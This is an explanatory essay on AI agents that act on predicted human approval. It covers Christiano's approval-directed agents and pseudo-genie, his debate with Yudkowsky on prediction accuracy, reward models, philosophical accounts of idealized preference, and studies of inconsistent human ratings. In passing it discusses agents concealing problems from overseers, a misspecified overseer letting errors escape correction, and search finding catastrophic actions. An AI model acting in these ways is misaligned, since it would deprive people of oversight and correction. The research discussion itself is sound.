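# Accuracy of models that predict human approval: fit to recorded ratings and truth about what people would judge

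## Agents that act on predicted approval

An approval predictor is a model that estimates how a person or group would rate an action or an answer. AI developers routinely collect people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, fit a model to those ratings, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. Some AI safety researchers have proposed going further, with a capable agent that chooses everything it does by predicting what one person, its overseer, would approve of, and seldom or never asks. The safety of such an agent depends on the accuracy of its predictions, which can mean how well they fit the overseer's recorded ratings or how well they match what the overseer would actually judge.

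### Christiano's proposal

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the design in *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a wiki where he and others argued about AI alignment in the mid-2010s. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a human called Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead rank actions by how far they advance some goal of its own.

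Suppose Arthur books Hugh's train journeys, and Hugh needs to get to his sister's wedding. Hugh could take an expensive direct train or two cheap trains with nine minutes to change between them. Hugh doesn't rate either option. Arthur predicts how highly Hugh would rate each and books the one with the higher predicted rating.

Because the rule uses the expected rating, the agent's choice depends on how Hugh scores actions as well as on how well the agent predicts those scores. In Christiano's example, Arthur can drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it assumes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Part of Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to rate actions according to the stakes, with a terrible rating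 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and a light penalty for needless caution. If the collapse gets 0, needless caution 0.995 and the right choice 1, staying put has an expected rating of about 0.995 and driving still has 0.99. Arthur now stays put, although its predictions are equally good in both cases.

Christiano acknowledges that the agent, Arthur, acts only on what looks good to both him and the human, Hugh, so the weaker judge of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. An approval-directed chess player, for example, makes moves that Hugh would think are good, which may differ from the actually good moves an ideal player would make.

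Arthur predicts Hugh's approval instead of asking for it mostly because there is too much to ask. In the summary of *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, a Future of Life Institute grant project, Christiano wrote that real human control becomes more limiting and more expensive as AI becomes more capable. He proposed letting an AI's behaviour follow what its operator would have done if involved. A hypothetical Hugh can oversee many Arthurs while the real Hugh does something else, and can go into far more detail than any employee would tolerate. In the Arbital essay, even if Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second, the hypothetical Hugh can think hard about every one, with powerful computers, assistants and hindsight if needed. Prediction is therefore supposed to provide a better judge than the real Hugh, as well as save him time.

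The arithmetic has not improved since. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, points out that a single person going about a day entertains several plans a second, which makes millions a year, and he reckons that a useful AI would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations. No one can hire people for that, so some learned substitute has to stand in for the human. Byrnes rejects the training methods that Christiano went on to develop, but he thinks the approval-directed idea may be worth rescuing. What happens when the substitute comes apart from the truth is one of two problems with it that he leaves open. (The other is that the imagined human may not understand the plans.)

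### Ratings, comparisons and reward models

Christiano described two ways Arthur could estimate Hugh's approval. If Arthur contained a system that could assign probabilities to ordinary sentences, its designers could state the question explicitly: how good would Hugh say the action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to consider it? In the harder case, which is closer to what developers do, Arthur learns only from examples of actions and the ratings they received, and has to extrapolate to unrated actions. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high.

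Practitioners ordinarily collect and label data, train a system on them, and deploy it, according to Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Christiano argues there that an analysis of agents guided by what a human would have said applies more or less directly to systems built this way. The thought experiments below are therefore closer to practice than they look.

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model by trial and reward, with rewards based on people's judgements), describes two main kinds of label. Ratings score one answer by itself, say from 1 to 5, while rankings record which of two answers is better. Some rankings are graded, as in an early interface for Anthropic's Claude that had eight points from "A much better" to "B much better" and no option for a tie. Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone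 trains on pairwise rankings and reduces them to just "chosen" and "rejected".

To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

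If the two scores are equal, the chance is one half. If the direct train scores 1 point more than the cheap journey, Hugh should prefer it about 73% of the time; with a gap of 3 points, about 95%. Training starts from the choices that people made and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible, usually by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice. Only gaps between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 2 does not mean "acceptable".

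A reward model is an approval predictor that developers fit to human ratings or comparisons and then use to train or steer another model. It takes a request and an answer and returns one number. Lambert notes that this number combines everything that influenced people's choices, from honesty and tone to their culture and the design of the screen they used.

Developers keep back some of their data to test whether a reward model has learned anything beyond its training examples. With 1,000 comparisons, for example, they might train the model on 900 and test it on the other 100. If it gives the higher score to the option the person chose in 75 of those, its held-out accuracy is 75%. A predictor's fit is its agreement with judgements that people actually gave, including held-back ones. Testing on held-back comparisons catches a model that has only memorised its examples. But these comparisons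 usually come from the same raters, judging the same sorts of answer on the same screens, so a high score gives no direct evidence about kinds of request missing from the data. Lambert also calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because training rewards the model for sorting preferences correctly, while developers care about the quality of the system they later train with it.

### Four things a prediction might be about

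In the train example, Arthur booked Hugh a cheap journey with a nine-minute change in March, and Hugh gave it four stars out of five. His four stars are a recorded rating, which is a judgement that a person gave and a system stored.

The wedding journey has no rating, and it will never get one if Arthur books it without asking for one. Still, there seems to be a rating Hugh would give. If asked on his phone between two meetings, he would look at the price, remember that March went well, and give four stars again. This is a counterfactual rating, the rating a person would give in a specified case if someone asked under specified conditions. The conditions are part of the definition because the rating may change with the wording of the question or the time of day.

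Now give Hugh an hour, the railway's punctuality figures and a reminder that the second train is the last of the evening. He finds that the first train often runs late, pictures himself on a platform while his sister cuts the cake, and gives two stars. His considered judgement, the rating he would give after more time, information or help, is lower than his quick one. (It is still a counterfactual rating in the broad sense, only under more generous conditions.)

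An action's merit is different from whether a person would approve of it. Suppose the railway has cancelled that last train but has not yet announced it. The booking is then a bad one, even if Hugh had studied the timetable for a week and given it five stars.

A predictor that gives the wedding journey four stars therefore matches the quick answer exactly but is far from the considered judgement. Whether that is an error depends on which of the two the designers wanted it to predict. True accuracy is how closely a predictor matches the counterfactual ratings it is meant to predict, in both rated and unrated cases. Fit to a sample of recorded ratings is evidence of true accuracy only for the kinds of case and the conditions of asking that the sample covers.

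Under Christiano's rule, Arthur estimates what Hugh would say after long thought, but most recorded ratings are not considered judgements of this kind. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano notes that a system can learn from examples of reflection only if somebody has actually done the reflecting, which limits the examples to something like week-long sessions between people and AI assistants. He calls it a big open question whether such sessions would leave a person well enough informed to judge the system's decisions.

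He is less worried about the gap between considered judgement and merit. In his example, one of two boxes holds a diamond, and an AI has to pick one. The overseer does not need to know where the diamond is. If the overseer thinks for at least as long as the AI, with at least as much evidence, then predicting the overseer's opinion is as good a guide as predicting the diamond's location. The argument is sound for the boxes, and it also covers the cancelled train, as long as Arthur has not heard of the cancellation either. It does not apply when the AI knows things that the overseer would not understand even with help, because an accurate prediction of approval can then point to the wrong box.

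### The pseudo-genie

In the comments under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano discussed how much harm a wrong prediction could do with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The page is about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a genie, an AI that carries out a series of human orders, each limited in scope, and can ask its user questions before and during the work. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a cautious genie would be much easier to build safely than an AI that decides for itself what is good in the long run. Christiano replied that a genie's only advantage over an agent that predicts its user is that the genie makes no prediction errors about humans, and he converted one into the other to make the comparison exact.

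A pseudo-genie is built from a genie that behaves safely as long as a human is involved. Wherever the genie would consult the human or give the human a chance to step in, the pseudo-genie calls the human with some small probability, perhaps 1%, and follows the answer. Otherwise, it predicts what the human would have replied and continues as if it had received that reply. The rest of the system is unchanged. The predictor needs some direct observations of the overseer, as Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* points out, and the occasional real calls provide them.

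The saving in human effort may be much larger than a factor of a hundred. Christiano observed that a person making a medium- or long-term decision will want advice from other AI systems. If those systems are genies too, each needs a human for its own decisions, and that human will also want advice, so he expected the human effort to grow exponentially.

His weak claim is that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too. He thought this obvious, and it nearly follows from the construction, because the two systems do the same things if every predicted reply is the one the human would have given. He conceded that the claim's relevance is less obvious, since even the best possible predictor cannot always be right. But he added that one might hope very powerful systems would predict accurately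 in the situations that actually arise.

The strong claim does not depend on that hope. Christiano holds that if the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless the original would have, or unless it makes a prediction that seems *obviously and badly* wrong. Ordinary mistakes are then tolerable. If Arthur misjudges how Hugh feels about window seats, Hugh will be a little annoyed. To do real damage, Arthur would have to predict that Hugh would order something that leads to his own death, and Arthur needs to know very little about Hugh to avoid that mistake.

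In his essay on act-based agents (his broader term for systems that follow a user's short-term preferences), also on Arbital, Christiano argues that an agent can start with an imperfect interpretation of what a person wants, because many interpretations close to the correct one are good enough. He expects an agent with any of these to ask the user what to do and not manipulate the answer, which over time corrects the remaining errors. Ryan Carey objected in a comment beneath the essay that this may hold for actions like those humans take, but that an agent searching hard for the top-scoring action can still find a catastrophic one.

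Christiano set aside one difficulty for the strong claim, which is that a system might come to believe it is in a simulation where an adversary is about to replace the human. The system would then make predictions that look absurd from outside.

### What "good enough" has to mean

Yudkowsky (2015) replied on 31 December, agreeing with the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong" and listing some things that might. One is memory, since a human who has really dealt with the last ninety-nine questions may answer the hundredth differently from a human who has seen none of them. If Hugh had already approved three late trains that week, he would refuse a fourth, but if he is asked only about the fourth, he may well approve it. The conversion might also change the questions put to the human and the pressure on the system to find questions that get a yes. Christiano had allowed for some of this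 when he remarked that the user of a pseudo-genie would have to give instructions slightly differently.

Yudkowsky had more trouble with the strong claim, because it depends on who finds a prediction obviously wrong. In a comment under the act-based essay, Christiano had discussed Yudkowsky's worry that a predictor might conclude that humans approve whatever maximises expected utility, fill in the utilities or the probabilities differently from how humans would, and so endorse something lethal. Christiano wrote that a human would find that prediction "comically bad", but he allowed that the question was how far it looks comical only because humans are the ones predicting humans. Yudkowsky's reply to the strong claim raises the same problem. A guess can be glaringly wrong to the person concerned and still be a sensible inference from everything the system has observed, as when only the human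 can see into certain barrels. He also worried about small omissions that add up, such as leaving out a remark that a person would make in only one round out of a hundred.

In the same comment as his two claims, Christiano said he was only arguing that an AI that works well with human involvement can be made to work with very little, given a solution to certain well-specified problems, namely "making good enough predictions about humans". He granted that these problems still involve some of what the two men called reflectively consistent degrees of freedom, which are choices that a capable reasoner could settle in different ways without finding an error in itself. A prediction still depends on the predictor's prior, the assumptions it starts with before seeing any data.

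Yudkowsky replied that he mostly agreed with this summary too, provided that "good enough" means "really actually accurate" and not merely reasonable given the data observed so far.

In the case of the wedding booking, suppose Hugh has rated forty cheap journeys with short changes, all on ordinary working days, and has given nearly all of them four stars or more. A statistician with only those ratings would reasonably predict four stars for the forty-first journey. If Hugh would in fact have said "not for the wedding", the prediction is good enough on the first reading but fails on the second. More testing on held-back ratings will not reveal the error, because none of them are for weddings. The weak claim requires the second reading, because its condition for safety is that the predicted reply is the one Hugh would have given, and a well-justified but wrong prediction does not meet that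 condition.

Yudkowsky was willing to call the stricter demand well specified. He thought it might be possible to meet it in full by examining a programmer's brain molecule by molecule and committing some amount of "mindcrime", Bostrom's term for moral harm done inside a computation. He expected the conversion to fail for most genies that anyone ought to build, because the predictions would not be accurate, or at least not knowably accurate, at the most critical moments.

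Christiano accepted that there would be errors. Earlier in the Arbital thread, he wrote that failures from mispredicting people do not look malignant. In his view, the system does something its users did not quite want for a while, which is regrettable in the way that any error about a practical task is. Yudkowsky compared the engineering to that of a space shuttle, which one O-ring at the wrong temperature can destroy. He was also sceptical that the easy predictions were the right ones to generalise from. He argued that a cautious genie could make a burrito with few side effects without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, and that learning this much caution is plausibly a lot easier than predicting human judgement completely and correctly. Christiano doubted that it was easier at all, because he did not see how a machine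 could follow an instruction such as "do no harm" without predicting what its user would call a harm.

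## Whether there is a fact about what a person would approve

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how accurately a machine could predict a person's replies, but both assumed that there is a fact about what the person would reply. This is easy to accept when the rating has been recorded. Hugh gave the March journey four stars, and a prediction either matches that or doesn't. But if Arthur books the wedding journey without asking, Hugh will never rate it, and a prediction of four stars can be right only if he *would* have given it four stars. The phrase "what Hugh would say" leaves out much of what his answer depends on, and psychologists have found that people often work out what they think only when asked.

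### What the question leaves open

Hugh already has two answers about the wedding journey: four stars on his phone between meetings, and two stars after an hour with the punctuality figures. Before "How would Hugh rate this?" can have just one answer, the designers have to settle at least these points:

- Which person gives the rating. Hugh pays for the ticket, but his sister also cares whether he arrives.
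- When that person gives it. Hugh may mind the fare on the day of booking and hardly think of it on the morning of the wedding.
- What the person knows. Arthur's choice at the bridge depended on Hugh knowing whether it would hold.
- How long the person thinks about it, and with what help.
- How the question reads. "Is this booking acceptable?" and "Is this the best booking?" may get different replies about the same train.
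- What state of mind the person is in. Hugh may be tired, or cross with his sister, or just back from a journey that went well.

What Hugh remembers of earlier questions belongs on this list too, as Yudkowsky pointed out.

A mistake in specifying the overseer or his state of mind need not be a disaster. In the Arbital essay that introduced Arthur, Christiano imagines that Hugh was feeling apathetic and judged actions only superficially. The agent would then behave half-heartedly, and people would soon notice, unless Hugh had also approved of hiding the problem. Accidentally specifying the wrong person could be harder to detect, because that person would have a reason to approve only of actions that look reasonable to the real Hugh, who would otherwise find and correct the mistake. Christiano thought this unlikely, since a botched description of Hugh would probably not describe another equally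 capable mind.

### Three ways of writing the target down

Christiano admitted in the same essay that he might be describing something incoherent, whose good properties would be true only in the empty sense that anything is true of a four-sided triangle. He didn't think he could dispel that worry, but he tried to reduce it by asking what the code for such an agent might look like if a black box handled the difficult task of prediction. The code would depend on what kinds of input the box could interpret.

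A box that handles ordinary sentences is the easiest to work with, because the designers can write conditions such as a few hours' thought into the question. If they want a more capable overseer, they only have to describe one. However, they rely on the machine to interpret phrases like "understood the current situation" as they do, and Christiano presents this as the case in which people share all their concepts with the machine.

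Christiano also considers the opposite extreme, a "math intuition module" that can assign probabilities only to exact statements, such as that a certain algorithm returns a certain output for a certain input. Hugh's approval after reflection would then need a purely mathematical definition. Christiano had written some such definitions and was hesitant about them, though he found it promising that anyone could make progress in such an extreme case. A formal definition removes the risk that the machine misinterprets a word, but it may still define something other than Hugh's approval after reflection.

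The third method uses only examples. Arthur models two series, its own observations and the approval values for its actions. Hugh can enter a value for any action at any time, even long afterward, but he doesn't have to. If Arthur is clever enough, it eventually learns that "approval" means whatever Hugh will enter later. This version sets no conditions on the entries, so the target is whatever value is entered, regardless of when or in what mood. Christiano noticed that someone else might also be able to enter values, and that these could affect Arthur's behaviour as soon as Arthur expected them. The prediction is also circular, because what Hugh enters later depends on what Arthur does now, so Arthur has to predict itself to predict him.

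Christiano expected real systems to fall between ordinary language and mathematics, with people and machines sharing some concepts but not others. He also suggested supplementing the examples with other facts about approval, which would gradually bring the third method closer to an explicit definition. Reward models are close to the pure version of that method, which uses examples alone. The conditions under which raters work determine what such a model predicts, whether or not the developers intended this.

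More time should make Hugh a better judge, but Christiano worried that it would also change him. He wrote that Hugh might reach a surprising verdict after very long thought, because his priorities could change through the thinking itself or through the discovery that he was inside a thought experiment. Hugh might care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Christiano considered this a severe problem for his earlier formal proposal, which involved what he called a "truly outlandish process of reflection", but a much smaller one for a few hours of thought. A few hours is close to real life, and the designers could make the situation more ordinary by specifying that Hugh spends those hours at his desk under completely normal conditions.

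This precaution gives up some of what made prediction attractive, since the hypothetical Hugh was supposed to be a better judge than the real one partly because he could think for so long. Christiano's answer is to strengthen the overseer gradually, because small changes are easier to predict than large ones and better AI assistants can help with each change. He expected only the overseer's values to stay the same throughout. But his worry gives reason to doubt that a person's values survive long reflection.

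### The case for a definite answer

There is a simple argument that a fact exists about what a person would approve. If Hugh's exact physical state at 2:10 on Tuesday is fixed, along with everything he will see and hear until he replies, the laws of nature determine how many stars he gives, or at least how likely each rating is. That result is a fact even if nobody can calculate it, just as there is a fact about how far a ball would have rolled if somebody had kicked it.

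Yudkowsky's remark about examining a programmer's brain molecule by molecule is consistent with this view. He and Christiano were both willing to call the prediction problem well specified, with caveats about the standard of accuracy and the predictor's prior, and neither claimed the answer would be easy to find.

Everyday life gives some support to the idea that there are facts about what a person would approve. People order for a friend who is late to a restaurant, and the friend can tell them whether they got it right. People also ask what they themselves would think in other circumstances. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on theories that ground value in a person's improved attitudes, treats questions such as "what would I think/feel if I understood this situation better?" as part of ordinary ethical reflection. It would be odd if nearly all of these questions lacked answers.

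The physical argument only works if every condition is specified, though. If the designers specify ten past two, one wording and a light lunch, there is an answer, but they have no reason to care about ten past two more than twenty past. If they leave the time open, they are asking about Hugh at many different times, and his answers may differ. So the argument shows that there are many facts about what Hugh would say in particular circumstances, but the designers still have to choose among them.

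### When the nearby cases disagree

A common philosophical account of such claims, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, considers the possible situations that differ from the real one as little as the "if" allows. Suppose somebody had asked Hugh about the wedding journey on Tuesday. If he gives four stars in all the closest situations, he would have given four stars. If he gives four in some and two in others, perhaps because the question sometimes arrives before lunch and sometimes after, the account supports neither rating.

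A reader commenting on Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about whether anyone can judge how good a life is, considered a person choosing between two lives. If some of the closest well-informed versions of that person recommend life A and others recommend life B, the commenter thought it reasonable to conclude that the lives are incomparable. He didn't think this counted against the method, since a theory of what is good for someone need not rank every pair of lives. Similarly, a good definition of baldness should not label one head bald and another not bald when they have almost the same amount of hair.

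Arthur has to book a train even if a theory leaves this question open. If there is no fact about whether Hugh would have given four stars or two, neither prediction is correct, and true accuracy is undefined for that case until the designers add a condition or change what they are trying to predict.

This problem wouldn't affect most of the catastrophes Christiano had in mind, since almost any version of Hugh would refuse an order that leads to his own death. Different versions of Hugh should disagree mostly about close calls, and in many of those it doesn't matter much which option Arthur chooses. But a close call can also have high stakes. For example, people can be undecided about whether to switch off a relative's life support, and small changes in how a doctor phrases the question might then change their answer.

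### Full information and its critics

Philosophers have argued for decades about a more ambitious version of Hugh's hour with the punctuality figures. According to a full-information account of a person's good, what is good for Hugh is roughly what he would want for himself if he knew everything relevant. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates the appeal of such a theory with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would not benefit her.

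*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) quotes two influential versions of these theories. Richard Brandt regarded desires as rational if they would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Peter Railton asked what a person would want himself to want if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without mistakes. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by Connie Rosati, describes this fully informed self as an "Ideal Advisor" whom the ordinary self could consult.

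Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. As Gwern reconstructs his reasoning, the advisor has to judge lives that a person might lead, but some things can be learned only by experiencing them, so the advisor would have to live each life to know enough about it. If it lives them one after another and remembers them, it brings knowledge into each new life that the person leading it would not have, and so may not live it the same way. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its judgements from different times may contradict one another, and the theory then needs a correct way to combine them.

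Suppose a hypothetical Hugh tries both train journeys before he rates them. He takes the cheap trains first, misses the connection and spends the evening on a platform. He then takes the direct train and enjoys it enormously, largely because he remembers that evening. If he had taken only the direct train, he might have spent the journey complaining about the fare. If the designers erase his memory between trips, they get one rating from a Hugh who is unhappy about the missed connection and another from a Hugh who is annoyed by the fare, and they still have to decide how to compare the two.

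Sobel objected more generally that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999, *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*). On this view, Hugh cares about trains and weddings in the way he does partly because he has one life and doesn't know how it will go. If he lost all his ignorance, it's unclear how much of his way of caring would be left for the advisor to report.

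Several people replied that Sobel demands too much. Gwern says the argument rests on the premise that the judging system must never make a mistake, and shows that this premise would rule out almost any ethical system. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general procedure can decide every question about what arbitrary programs will do. So if a bomb goes off only when a certain program halts, an agent following almost any moral theory may be unable to work out what to do. A system that is allowed some errors can also work with incomplete information. Stephen Campbell made a similar case in a 2006 thesis, which compares lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Murphy himself thought that a theory that required less information might escape the criticisms.

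Giving Hugh a few hours at a desk is a modest condition of this kind. He can look up how often the first train runs late without living through every possible journey, so Sobel's objection hardly affects that version of the target. The objection is stronger against the hypothetical Hugh who has hindsight, assistants and unlimited time. Loeb's doubts, in Gwern's summary, also grow with the amount of information. Learning enough might take lifetimes, and the judgement might keep changing as Hugh learned more.

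Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raised a different problem, which arises even if the advisor can reach a verdict. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) describes Rosati as claiming that the judgements of our fully informed selves lack authority for us. A person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and the informed self may have come to care about other things. Murphy compares this objection with Ronald Dworkin's objection to John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from a contract between imaginary people. Dworkin asked why an imaginary agreement should bind real people.

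Rosati also argued that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, even though she may have ideals that conflict with those motives and may want to become someone else. Beaulieu replied that the ideals belong among the motives. If Hugh wishes he cared less about money, a description of what moves him should include that wish.

Neither Sobel nor Rosati was writing about machines that predict ratings. A defender of Arthur can reply that a full-information account defines what it is for something to be good for Hugh, whereas Arthur's designers use Hugh's considered judgement only as a guide for booking trains, which can be useful without defining what is good for him. But Rosati's problem returns in practice if long reflection leads the hypothetical Hugh to lose interest in weddings, as Christiano feared it might. Arthur could then predict the hypothetical Hugh's verdict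 perfectly and still book a journey that the actual Hugh hates.

A comment beneath Gwern's post quotes an argument by David Enoch that helps with choosing the conditions under which to predict Hugh's approval. People make sure that a watch has a charged battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, they would not have this reason to check the battery. In the same way, giving Hugh the punctuality figures makes sense if his rating is supposed to track something beyond itself, such as whether he will reach the church. If the rating doesn't track anything, it is harder to say why an hour's thought should be better than a minute's. So the designers need some idea of what Hugh's approval is for before they can choose the conditions.

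### Predicting a spread of answers

Arthur could predict how often Hugh would give each possible answer across a range of occasions, rather than predicting one answer. If Hugh gives the cheap journey four stars on 70% of those occasions and two stars on the rest, Arthur doesn't need to say which of the two he "would" give. A predictor that assigns 70% to four stars is right and one that assigns 95% is wrong, though no single reply could show this.

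Defenders of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, have responded in the same way. The LessWrong user crazy88 co-wrote an article on whether the proposal is vulnerable to the same objections as Ideal Advisor theories. One of these objections, from Sobel, is that there would be too many advisors with different opinions. A commenter replied that the proposal had included a range of possibilities from the beginning. He thought the number of voices was limited only by how many the available hardware could model.

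This deals with simple indeterminacy. If the closest possible Hughs disagree, Arthur should predict that disagreement. But somebody has to decide which occasions the percentage covers and how much weight to give them.

Suppose Hugh would always give the expensive direct train three stars. When asked about the cheap trains on his phone at work, he gives them four stars 80% of the time and two stars 20% of the time, for an expected rating of 3.6. At home in the evening, he gives them four stars 30% of the time and two stars 70% of the time, for an expected rating of 2.6. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating, so it books the cheap trains if the designers count only the working day and the direct train if they count only the evenings. If they weight both equally, it books the cheap trains, which have an expected rating of 3.1 against 3 for the direct train. Even if all these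 predictions are perfectly accurate, the booking depends on how the designers weight the two settings, which no amount of data about Hugh's answers can determine.

A distribution of answers doesn't solve the problem of authority either. If reflection has made most of the hypothetical Hughs indifferent to weddings, an accurate percentage of their votes is no more binding on the real Hugh than a single vote. A distribution can represent contradictory verdicts from Sobel's forgetful advisor, but the designers still have to decide how to combine them. It is still a better target than a single answer, because it replaces a question that has no answer with one that has an answer for every choice of weights.

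### Answers formed in the asking

So far, each hypothetical Hugh has had an opinion about the journey, even if the opinions differed. Social scientists have long had evidence that people often answer questions without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, applied that evidence to the ratings that developers use to train chatbots.

Research on non-attitudes, the answers people give without holding a stable opinion, goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. He found in 1964 that people's answers to the same survey questions on several political issues were only weakly correlated over time. Many seemed to have no stable opinion for the survey to measure. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes greatly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

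With constructed preferences, the person does have relevant feelings and beliefs but forms a preference from them only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence in 1995. People may choose A over B and yet give B a higher score when they rate the two separately. They also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. People who already had a complete ranking of the options would not do this.

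Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same patterns in two sets of ratings. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful requests are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

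The PRISM figure needs some caution, because similar prompts can receive different answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses as well as identical prompts, so more than half may reflect reasonable differences in opinion about two different answers. In 44 of those 65 pairs the model was also the same, which means that one person scored exactly the same exchange twice. Those two scores differed by 35 points on average.

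The researchers sorted these 44 by hand and classed 25 as non-attitudes, such as one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a chatbot that replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reader can see as balanced or evasive. Four more looked like carelessness, and one looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled. The sorting relied partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, so their finding that all the inconsistencies about greetings and similar content were non-attitudes follows to some extent from how they defined the category. Since they selected the 44 for being inconsistent, the counts describe the kinds of inconsistency and not how common inconsistency is.

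PluriHarms gives a better idea of how common it is, though from only seven pairs of prompts. Three of the pairs made the same request in different words. Across 281 comparisons, people's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for a plan to do much the same thing. On this evidence, most people judge most requests fairly steadily when the wording changes, but a substantial minority of judgements change a great deal.

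Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in one direction rather than averaging out. They compared how much each person's scores varied among prompts on the same harmful theme with how much they varied among random groups of prompts that the person had scored. The half of the annotators who varied less by this measure gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. The researchers report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

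The 18.6% figure is less solid than it sounds because it comes from small panels. The researchers describe a simulation in which they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the half of annotators with less variable scores, and for 11 when they drew only from the other half, but they don't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. Their measure also doesn't test whether people give the same answer twice. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from terrible ones on the same theme will have variable scores too, and may be the better judge. The results do show that a "majority judgement" can depend heavily on whose answers the developers keep, but the researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

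Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested more directly whether people notice when their choices are switched. He drew on Slovic's work and on a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, in which people chose between photographs of faces and usually failed to notice when the experimenters handed them the one they had rejected. Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to pick the better chatbot answer in 20 pairs and sometimes explain why. On four of the 20 trials, the page that asked for the explanation showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

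Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people detected none of their four. One participant read two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about Venus being linked with the Devil. After the swap, they praised the other explanation, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, for giving "specific and accurate information".

The 9% probably underestimates how many swaps people noticed in some way. Two language models judged the written explanations and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that this was not the answer they had picked. Criticising the answer on the screen did not count. Some people wrote reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, although they hadn't objected to any swap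 at the time. As Wu points out, a rating system cannot record doubts that people keep to themselves.

The experiment casts doubt on the idea that people explain a choice by looking up a stored preference, but it does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. Wu didn't ask people to choose again, and someone can have a steady preference for one answer and still be careless about what a web page later attributes to them. Wu also cites earlier studies in which such false feedback changed what people chose afterwards and how they intended to vote. So a question can change Hugh's preferences. If the booking screen wrongly tells him that he liked the cheap trains last time, he may find reasons to like them and then prefer them next time.

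### A 75% tendency as a fact

Someone who wants to predict approval can accept all of this, because a preference can be predictable even if it did not exist before the question was asked. If a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a fact about the person, and a model can learn it. Economists and statisticians have long used models in which choices are partly random. In the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, a 75% chance of choosing A corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 points between the scores of A and B.

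Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that 75% can reflect a weak preference, and that training on it is defensible when a person's judgments vary because they weigh legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. Hugh, for example, sometimes thinks first of the fare and sometimes of his sister, and both are good reasons.

Non-attitudes are an exception, because the person has no preference for the variation to reveal. Suppose one person is torn between two charities and picks each half the time, while another has never heard of either and clicks at random. A predictor that gives each charity a 50% chance is equally accurate for both people. But only the first would be sorry if either charity lost its funding, so an agent that treats the two people alike misses a difference that should affect how it acts.

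Their other exception is variation that depends on features such as surface wording or the order of the options. Suppose Hugh chooses journey A 75% of the time, whichever order the screen lists the journeys in. His colleague always chooses A when it is listed first and half the time when it is listed second. If each order is equally common, she also chooses A 75% of the time. The formula gives both of them the same gap of 1.1 points, although much of hers comes from a preference for the top of the list. A model that knows the order can predict her choices better, but the designers presumably don't want Arthur to learn that a journey is better when it is at the top.

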